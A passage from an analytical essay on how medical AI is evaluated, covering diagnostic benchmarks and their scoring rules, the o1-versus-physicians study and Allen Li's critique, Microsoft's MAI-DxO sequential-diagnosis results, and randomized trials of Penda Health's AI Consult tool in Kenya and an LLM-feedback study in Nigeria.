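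The agents showed the same tendency across the benchmark. When the chart did not settle the question, they still gave a firm verdict 21% to 55% of the time, depending on the agent. When the chart was clear, they deferred only 7% to 17% of the time. The benchmark is based on fixed standards, and it exposed this weakness in judgment. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem on the altered exam questions.

Chatrath and colleagues also rescored the agents, crediting a correct verdict only if the agent had taken none of the shortcuts that clinicians had prohibited. This lowered scores by 4.8 to 14.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7%, close to the leaders, to 57.9%. The lower score is too harsh if the shortcuts were sound, but it is the better guide to how the agent would do on the next patient if its correct answers were lucky. Some of the marked errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which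 three AI systems produced, although the key matched clinicians' independent judgment in 91% of the sampled cases that had a defined answer.

### Points for naming the guideline

In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, released in November 2026, the rubric may make models look worse than they are. The benchmark includes 319 questions about guidelines and 365 real laboratory reports from Chinese patients. The model receives each report with a little background and must identify the clinical problem itself. The ten models earned only 18% to 45% of the available points.

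| Step | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Identifying the abnormal results and other relevant facts | 77% |
| Calculating scores or corrected values | 39% |
| Stating the relevant rule and naming its source | 17% |
| Applying the rule to the patient | 37% |
| Recommending what to do next | 16% |

The prompt asked for an interpretation of the case but not for sources, so a reply could reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose points for not naming the guideline, which was usually a Chinese one. Every model did better at applying the rule than at stating and sourcing it, as one would expect if they often used a guideline without mentioning it. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is a good reason to want sources, but a model that omits them when not asked for them isn't necessarily less competent.

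This explains only part of the low scores. If every criterion counted equally, removing the ones about rules and sources would raise the models' average on these reports from about 33% to about 40%. The models also rarely gave the next steps the physicians expected, which matter more to a patient than a citation does. Some of these omissions may again be due to the prompt, since a request to interpret a report isn't clearly a request for a plan.

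OpenEvidence, whose guideline-directed plan would have raised the 87-year-old woman's furosemide dose, scored highest on the laboratory reports, at 45%. It led mainly because it was better at calculating and applying rules, not at naming sources. A tool built around guidelines may do very well when a guideline fits the patient and badly when it doesn't, although one patient and one benchmark are weak evidence for that.

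Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians, so nobody knows whether their rubric lowers AI's rank relative to physicians as well as its score. A doctor explaining a blood test to a colleague probably wouldn't cite the guideline either, and a doctor who writes only three sentences could easily lose more points than the models do.

The benchmark also penalizes dangerous errors much more heavily than HealthBench does. A reply that contains any error listed as safety-critical scores 0 for that case. If suggesting ibuprofen were on the list, the long reply about the father's head injury would score 0 instead of 0.60, and the short reply would rank higher with 0.47.

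## Models against physicians on difficult diagnostic cases

If protocols inflate AI's scores, AI should do less well against doctors on cases that no guideline settles. The most prominent evidence against this prediction is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians in six experiments and reported that the models outperformed the physicians in all of them.

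### Five experiments on written cases

The largest experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences, difficult real cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) publishes for teaching. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, read each case and wrote a differential diagnosis of any length. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. Physicians in an earlier study had attempted 101 of the same cases, and o1-preview was more accurate than they were, both in its first guess and in its first ten.

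o1-preview may have seen some of these cases in training. It scored 79.8% on those published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the percentages imply only about 34 later cases, so the check could have missed a moderate effect.

NEJM Healer is a set of virtual patients for teaching clinical reasoning. Two physicians graded write-ups of 20 cases, each divided into four stages, using a 10-point scale for how well the reasoning was documented. o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. These scores measure process rather than outcome, and a doctor has less reason than a model to spell out every step. The researchers also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list of possible diagnoses included at triage, which matters more for safety.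 o1-preview was not significantly better than the doctors on this measure, although the comparison included only 18 cases.

The most widely quoted result comes from the five Grey Matters cases, which are based on real patients. Answering them means deciding what to do next for a patient, so they come closer than the other experiments to testing judgment about care. Twenty-five experts had helped develop the cases and their rubric for an earlier trial. o1-preview's median score was 89%. Physicians had scored 34% with ordinary references, such as internet search, and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone had scored 42%.

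On six "Landmark" cases that have never been made public, o1-preview scored 97%, while physicians using ordinary references scored 74%. The estimated lead was 20 points, but with so few cases the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41 points.

The fifth experiment asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test result. An expert panel had derived the right answers from published research, so a good score didn't depend on sharing a panel's habits of judgment, unlike on a script concordance test. An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gives the median answers of 553 clinicians and the two models. These are the answers after a positive test.

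| Disease | Right answer | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood flow to the heart) | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Both o1-preview and the clinicians badly overestimated the chance of pneumonia and of a urinary infection. On the other two conditions, o1-preview was about right and the typical clinician was far off. The models in the script concordance studies had overreacted to new facts, but here the clinicians often overreacted too, and more than o1-preview did.

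### Seventy-six emergency patients

The last experiment is the most convincing because it used real patients picked at random. All 76 had come to the emergency department of a Boston hospital and been admitted. The researchers took the text in each patient's record at three points: triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine each read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or a model, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

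| Lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

A list counted as correct if any diagnosis on it was right or very close, so the table doesn't show how often the top diagnosis was right. At triage, o1's list was correct for nine more patients than one physician's and 13 more than the other's. At admission, it was correct for two more patients than the better physician's.

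Nobody wrote these cases to fit a guideline or to make a good puzzle. They represent hospital work better than almost any test discussed so far, though they leave out patients the department sent home. If AI's skill depended on clear-cut questions with codified answers, it should have done worse than the physicians on them.

The task was still narrower than emergency medicine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to a press release that described the model as better at "emergency room decisions". The participants wrote second opinions from notes and didn't treat anyone. The two physicians, who were internists rather than emergency doctors, couldn't look at the patient or ask questions, so they lacked much of the information a doctor normally uses.

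### Allen Li's reply

*Science* has since published an electronic letter about the paper, and Allen Li reproduces the letter in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. Li accepts that the paper documents real progress and calls the emergency experiment well engineered. He objects to using the 89% and 34% from Grey Matters as proof that AI reasons better than doctors.

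Li objects mainly to the rubric, which is largely additive, a weakness it shares with HealthBench. One question, about a patient with unintended weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient has trouble getting enough food. A doctor who names only the few tests she would order first can't score well. Another question, about antibiotics, gives no points for clinically wrong choices, but Li reports that the rest of the rubric is mostly additive.

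Li found similar leniency in how the researchers graded test plans for the published conferences. In one case the patient turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and the hospital's first diagnostic test was a CT scan of the intestine. o1-preview suggested more than 30 tests, including one for a bacterial infection that people catch from animals and, "if indicated", a bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark, even though going through all of it could have been hard on the patient.

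Li is right about the rubric, but the rubric probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An additive rubric should have helped GPT-4 as well, yet GPT-4 scored 42%, only 8 points above the physicians. o1-preview may have written much longer answers than GPT-4, or it may have recommended better actions. Its graders may also have been more generous than those who marked GPT-4 and the physicians in the earlier trial. Comparing the length of the answers would help separate these explanations.

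Some of the other experiments gave no reward for long lists. On the six Landmark cases, the rubric gave credit for no more than three next steps, and o1-preview's estimated lead was still 20 points. Li counts these cases among those where AI's advantage was "small or absent" because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but six cases are too few to show whether the lead was real. On the 101 conferences that physicians had also attempted, o1-preview led on its first guess, where a long list is no help. Li also notes that every group overestimated the probability of uncommon conditions, but the earlier version's figures show that for breast cancer after a positive test, clinicians did so and o1-preview did not.

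Li also points out that o1's lead over the two internists on the emergency patients shrank as information accumulated. He describes o1 as narrowly better when information was sparse and equivalent at admission, though his letter wrongly treats the percentages as top-diagnosis accuracy. "Equivalent" fits the comparison with the better physician, but o1 was still 12 points ahead of the other. The gap may also have narrowed because the text from the later stages included the treating doctors' own assessments, according to the methods in the earlier version of the paper. By admission, a participant could do well by repeating what the admitting doctor had written, and the scores would then converge even if o1 remained the better diagnostician. Triage is therefore the cleaner comparison, although the nurse's notes there also included a presumptive diagnosis.

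Li's remaining objection is that five of the six experiments used physicians' scores from earlier studies. This is correct, so different people graded the model and the physicians. In a summary above the letter, he mistakenly adds that the physicians had worked on different cases, when the comparisons used the same ones. A change of graders could plausibly move a score by several points, but the graders would have to be extremely lenient to move it by 55.

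Brodeur and colleagues make some of the same concessions. They write that cases clinicians have "cleaned up" may overstate how well a model handles messy records, and that emergency decisions are often more about what to do immediately and where to send the patient than about the diagnosis. They also report no robust improvement over earlier models on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the Landmark cases. The published version's title no longer includes the word "superhuman", which was in the 2024 title.

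Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, said in an interview for Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that the models' diagnostic performance was "not just an artifact" of written vignettes, because it held up with real clinical data. He didn't discuss the management rubric. He also said that deploying such a model would not by itself make a difference to patients, and that models are poor at gathering information from a room, a physical examination and a round of phone calls.

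### Paying for each test

A benchmark can discourage a model from listing everything by showing what each item costs. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built one at Microsoft from 304 of the *NEJM* conferences. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils that antibiotics haven't cured. A doctor or an AI can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis.

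Another model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. A round of questions counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300, and tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023.

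The player may give only one final diagnosis, which a third model marks from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as correct. A correct diagnosis with an unrelated one added gets a 3, so a player who hedges this way is marked wrong. Spending doesn't lower the accuracy score, so a player can still order more tests to improve accuracy, but their cost is reported next to the score.

Microsoft also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the favourite, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The 2025 results, with OpenAI's o3 as the model inside MAI-DxO, were:

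| Player | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 on its own spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians. This fits a later finding that Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, where the tests and referrals that models recommended for 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. So Li's suspicion that models order too much seems justified for models without special instructions. But MAI-DxO with a budget spent less than the physicians and was about as accurate as o3 alone, which suggests that o3 didn't need most of those extra tests.

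One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had been drinking hand sanitizer. The model alone flagged an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, he was asked whether he had swallowed any hand sanitizer and said yes. A test confirmed it, bringing the total cost to $795.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced the results, put the accuracy at "up to 85%" and described the system as more cost-effective than physicians. The 85% came from the combined panels, which spent more than twice as much per case as the physicians. The setting that spent less than the physicians scored 79.9%.

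### The doctors who took Microsoft's test

Microsoft's 2025 comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care physicians and the other four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the published cases are online and a search could have found the answer. In practice, a generalist with one of these patients would look things up, ask a colleague, and probably refer the patient to a specialist. The best of the 21 doctors solved 41% of the cases.

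The version that *Science* published in October 2026 relaxed this limit. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reports that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), a news report that quotes the paper, puts accuracy on the *NEJM* cases at 36.1% for these physicians and about 22% for physicians working without references. MAI-DxO, now running on GPT-5, scored 83.2%. If the two groups of physicians were otherwise similar, banning references had lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 14 points, and MAI-DxO still led by about 47 points when references were allowed.

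The researchers added 325 cases of patients admitted from a hospital's emergency department. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases and the physicians scored 46.8%. The lead was smaller than on the *NEJM* cases but still 33.5 points, and nobody had selected these cases for a journal. Microsoft's page for *SDBench*, the benchmark by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the source as hospital records "closer in form to discharge summaries".

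One of the new paper's examples is a patient with months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy. GPT-5 surely had information about scurvy, but it made the same kind of mistake as the models that kept a familiar diagnosis in MedEinst's trap cases. A more systematic procedure helped here too.

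These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the inflation thesis, that AI does well only where a written rule supplies the answer. But some of AI's lead comes from its breadth of knowledge. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these diseases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. A model trained on text about every disease has a large advantage over a generalist on a rare one, but a much smaller advantage over the specialist who treats it.

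Recognising a rare disease is also different from deciding when to depart from a rule. The 87-year-old woman with swollen feet had common illnesses, and her doctor showed skill by cutting a drug when following a guideline would have meant increasing it. Of the experiments described here, only Grey Matters dealt much with treatment, and its rubric was the most doubtful.

Microsoft's benchmark also can't show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the *NEJM* patients were healthy, and the emergency patients were all ill enough to be admitted to hospital. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and five of them have a rare disease. An AI that finds four of the five but also suspects the disease in 3% of the others would send about 30 people for tests they don't need, and the benchmark would record only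 how many of the five it found.

MAI-DxO has not yet been used with real patients. Lapid reports that Microsoft will next test how well the system triages people in the waiting room of the Boston hospital where Brodeur and colleagues found their 76 emergency cases.

### Why the same skill can look excellent or poor

Rao and colleagues tested newer models than o1-preview and found that the models failed on differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The apparent conflict with the o1-preview result probably comes mostly from what each team counted as success.

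| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helpful or very close diagnosis is anywhere on the list (o1-preview) | 97.9% |
| The correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list (o1-preview) | 78.3% |
| The correct diagnosis is first on the list (o1-preview) | 52% |
| The whole list matches the answer key (Rao's models, other cases) | Often below 20% |

The top three rows show scores for the same lists, which the model wrote for the same 143 patients. The score differs by 46 points depending only on the scoring rule.

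Suppose a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the answer key lists four plausible causes: a clot, pneumonia, heart failure and a heart attack. A model lists all four and adds asthma. It passes under the lenient rule, and would still pass if it added 20 more diseases, but it fails under the strict rule because of the asthma. A doctor who lists only the clot and pneumonia also passes under the lenient rule and fails under the strict one.

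The lenient rule makes some sense for a second opinion, because overlooking a clot is usually much worse than mentioning asthma. But it also gives full marks to a list of 25 diseases, which would be little use to a doctor deciding what to test for.

Rao's test included no doctors, so it gives no reason to think that strict scoring would put them ahead of AI. A fair comparison should give both sides the same cases and not reward extra entries. Two of the comparisons here do so, the first guesses on the 101 conferences and the single final diagnosis in Microsoft's test, and the models beat the physicians in both.

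## The Kenyan trial that measured patients' outcomes

The models in Brodeur's and Microsoft's comparisons diagnosed patients who had already been treated, so their scores can't show whether anyone would have recovered faster. The best evidence on that comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often no senior colleague to consult.

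### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes, but the officer makes every decision. It runs whenever she finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an LLM, checks the notes so far against instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves an alert. If it finds no problem, the officer sees a green checkmark. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, and a serious one produces a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.

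Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The tool flagged his high heart rate with a yellow alert to check his heart, and through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the alert. She finds the tool's advice helpful only about half the time.

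In 2019 Penda began automating part of its written protocol without an LLM, by adding decision trees for some common conditions to its records system. Within a year, adherence to guidelines had risen from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. But the decision trees covered few situations, and officers still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and managing patients. Penda introduced AI Consult to help with these problems.

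### Fewer errors, according to physicians who read the notes

Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

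The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnostic errors. This makes the verdict on any single visit less trustworthy, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Random disagreement among raters who don't know which group a visit came from usually makes a real difference harder to detect.

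Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached nearly 40% of them. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Korom and colleagues called for larger studies designed to measure patients' outcomes.

### What the randomized trial found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians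 who didn't know which officers had used the AI decided which events counted as treatment failures.

The physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and again preferred those written with AI. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for comprehensive notes. An odds ratio of 1.74 means that if half of the ordinary notes reached a given grade, about 64% of the AI-assisted ones would.

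Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure with AI Consult to an 8% increase. Few patients died or were hospitalized, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other.

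### Why the adjusted figure leans the other way

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds ratio suggests that AI reduced failures. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The most likely cause is that the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 8.6% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the AI group's and 13% of the other group's. If failure was more common at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group's patients, for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison made AI Consult look worse than it was.

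In this invented example, AI reduces the failure rate by a quarter at both clinics, but most of the AI group's patients attend the clinic where failure is more common.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

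The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall. Differences between officers could have had a similar effect, for instance if a few officers in the AI group saw many patients and had unusually high failure rates.

The researchers were right to use adjustment in their main analysis, because with only 103 officers to assign, chance can easily leave the groups unbalanced. But a result that changes direction after adjustment depends more on the statistical model than one that doesn't. Michigan Public's report gives the adjusted result as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that it was not statistically significant. Readers would not guess from this description that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

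### Malaria tests, blood pressure and antibiotics

Agweyu and colleagues also checked how officers handled several conditions with fairly specific guidelines. Officers shouldn't automatically give antibiotics for a fever, for example, and should test for malaria before treating it. If AI Consult mainly helped officers follow protocols, their handling of these conditions should have improved.

| | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
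|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including none | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 24% | 20% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Young children assessed and diagnosed with malnutrition | 36% | 38% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Patients classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

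Only the diabetes result was statistically significant, and the AI group did worse on it. The researchers suggest that AI Consult helped officers recognise people who already had diabetes, which would have removed them from the at-risk category. But there were 32 diabetes diagnoses in the AI group and 33 in the other, which gives this explanation little support.

Some of these comparisons were too small to reveal much. For example, only 59 patients received malaria drugs. The blood pressure result is more informative because it covers more than 5,500 adults. Its interval makes an increase in diagnoses of more than about 8% unlikely, although blood pressure is easy to measure and has a written cutoff.

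Officers with AI Consult did prescribe slightly cheaper antibiotics, saving about 15 cents per patient, while the LLM cost 4 cents. This suggests AI Consult changed some prescriptions as well as the notes.

### Better notes or better care

Physicians in both studies judged an officer's care from her notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. In an invented example, one officer sees a child, writes "ear pain" and prescribes an antibiotic. Another prescribes the same drug to a similar child but also records a bulging eardrum, no allergies and advice to return if the fever lasts. A reviewer would probably rate the second officer's diagnosis and treatment higher, even though both children got the same drug.

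The 2025 study's raters also used a standard similar to the tool's. Their instructions called for "individualized and guideline-concordant" treatment, and AI Consult's prompt contained a summary of guidelines. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the notes instead, the AI group had 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer when physicians graded them. The researchers acknowledge that the larger drop could be because an LLM had also guided the notes.

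A study in Nigeria compared the judgments of physicians who had seen the patients with those of physicians who had read only the records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked health workers at two clinics to write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, then judged both plans without being told which was the revised one. For 59 patients, academic physicians also compared the plans using only the written records.

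The academic physicians found errors in about 16 percentage points fewer of the revised plans than of the originals. For the same 59 patients, the treating physicians found a drop of only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Across the 450 patients in the main comparison, the difference was less than 1 point, even though the treating physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, so a large improvement was possible. The health workers said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

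Laboratory tests also showed little benefit. After the LLM's feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. They also avoided some unnecessary testing by dropping 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative.

The academic physicians may still have been right. They had more training, and they seem to have disagreed with the treating physicians mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. A doctor treating a cough may undervalue a drug that prevents a stroke in ten years, but she may also know that the patient can't afford it or won't take it. The 59 patients were not a random sample, because the researchers chose cases where the treating physicians had seen serious harm or a large change between the plans. The treating physicians never used the LLM's advice,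 so the study can't show how patients would have fared on either plan.

Better documentation therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement in Kenya, but nobody knows how much. Physicians could test this directly by examining Penda's patients themselves and then grading the officers' plans.

### Illnesses that go away by themselves

Another possibility is that officers did treat patients better, but most would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients need little treatment. Even a meaningful improvement in an officer's reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

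The 2025 study supports this. Its figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. But more than 95% of the patients Penda reached felt better after eight days, so most of these errors can't have prevented a quick recovery. Some may have been harmless, such as an unnecessary drug for a cold. Others may do harm much later, or may not have been errors.

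Two weeks is also too short to measure some of the most important benefits. A boy with an undetected heart defect could get over his cold and count as a treatment success, and high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms for years.

A measure that counts repeat visits could also make an officer who correctly refuses an antibiotic look worse. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. This is probably because some people want an antibiotic whether or not they need it, and look for another clinic if they don't get one. The trial's physicians reviewed each reported event before counting it as a failure, which should limit this problem but may not remove it.

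The trial can't distinguish this explanation from the one about better notes, because both predict higher grades and similar recovery rates. Researchers could learn more by studying sicker patients, because better treatment would be more likely to change their outcomes within weeks.

### Advice that officers didn't follow

Officers also left much of the advice unused. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues and judged 91.8% of the tool's outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified 71.6% of the time.

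Officers have a reason to ignore some alerts when a case doesn't fit the protocol. In the 2025 study, one officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But the physicians in the trial, who could also read the notes, sided with the officers in only slightly more than a quarter of cases.

The 2025 study's safety reports included two patients whose deaths the researchers thought AI Consult might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have the tool. A hidden copy that Penda ran for comparison had produced several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose officer had the tool. AI Consult recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not always display at that stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

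Persuading officers to use the advice improved their grades. In the 2025 study's first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each officer how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her peers. The reduction rose to 13%. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it measured AI Consult's effect in ordinary use, not the effect it could have if officers acted on every good alert.

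This doesn't show that patients would have been healthier if officers had followed more of the alerts. Comparing patients whose officers followed the alerts with other patients wouldn't show it either, because officers who follow alerts probably do other things better too. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some officers to receive coaching, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other officers' patients.

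Following more of the LLM's advice isn't always better, either. In Nigeria, only 53% of its recommendations would have brought a health worker's plan closer to the treating physician's. The share was 58% among the recommendations that health workers followed, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful ones. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that human review did little to filter out unhelpful advice.

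### Too few failures to detect a modest benefit

The trial's size is the only explanation that can be assessed directly from its own data. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect for a pop-up. The confidence interval narrowly excludes a benefit that large but easily includes a reduction of a quarter, which could be very worthwhile.

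The researchers estimate that AI Consult prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, though the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. At 4 cents per patient, the LLM would cost $40 per 1,000 patients, or $8 per failure prevented. That excludes software, training and officers' time, and the true benefit may be zero. But at that price, even a benefit too small for this trial to detect could justify using the tool.

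Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that finding out would take a much larger trial, with about 139,000 people. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to an LLM and outcomes with more clinical meaning, such as death. Researchers can easily attribute the quality of a note to AI Consult, but a death two weeks later may have had many other causes.

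A larger trial could establish whether patients benefit, but it wouldn't by itself explain a null result. If 139,000 patients did no better with AI, the notes might have improved while the care did not, the illnesses might have resolved anyway, or officers might have ignored the advice that mattered.

The trial compared officers with and without AI, but never compared AI with experts, so it doesn't measure inflation as defined here. It does show that a process measure can improve considerably without a detectable change in patients' outcomes. Similarly, Medicare's hospital scores were only weakly related to deaths. Someone who looked only at the graded notes would have been more confident about AI Consult than the trial warrants.

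GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which might give better advice. But only about 2% of patients at Penda had a treatment failure, and a better model can't help patients who were going to recover anyway.

### A trial in which AI alerts reduced deaths

AI improved patients' survival in at least one large trial, although the AI was not an LLM. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* describes the trial, which included nearly 16,000 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. Some patients' doctors received AI alerts based on the patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, while the other patients received usual care. Deaths from any cause within 90 days were 17% lower in the alert group, a statistically significant difference.

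The Taiwanese trial had less than twice as many patients as the Kenyan one. Its success suggests that an alert can help if it reaches doctors whose patients are at real risk of dying soon, but it doesn't show that advice from an LLM would have the same effect. Topol also reports that reducing deaths wasn't the main goal of any of the 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI. Most measured an intermediate result, such as whether a doctor found a polyp.

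Few trials of LLMs have tracked patients' health so far. Agweyu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Tao and colleagues of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist, but that trial focused on how the clinics ran and what patients thought of the service.

### When members of the public ask the questions

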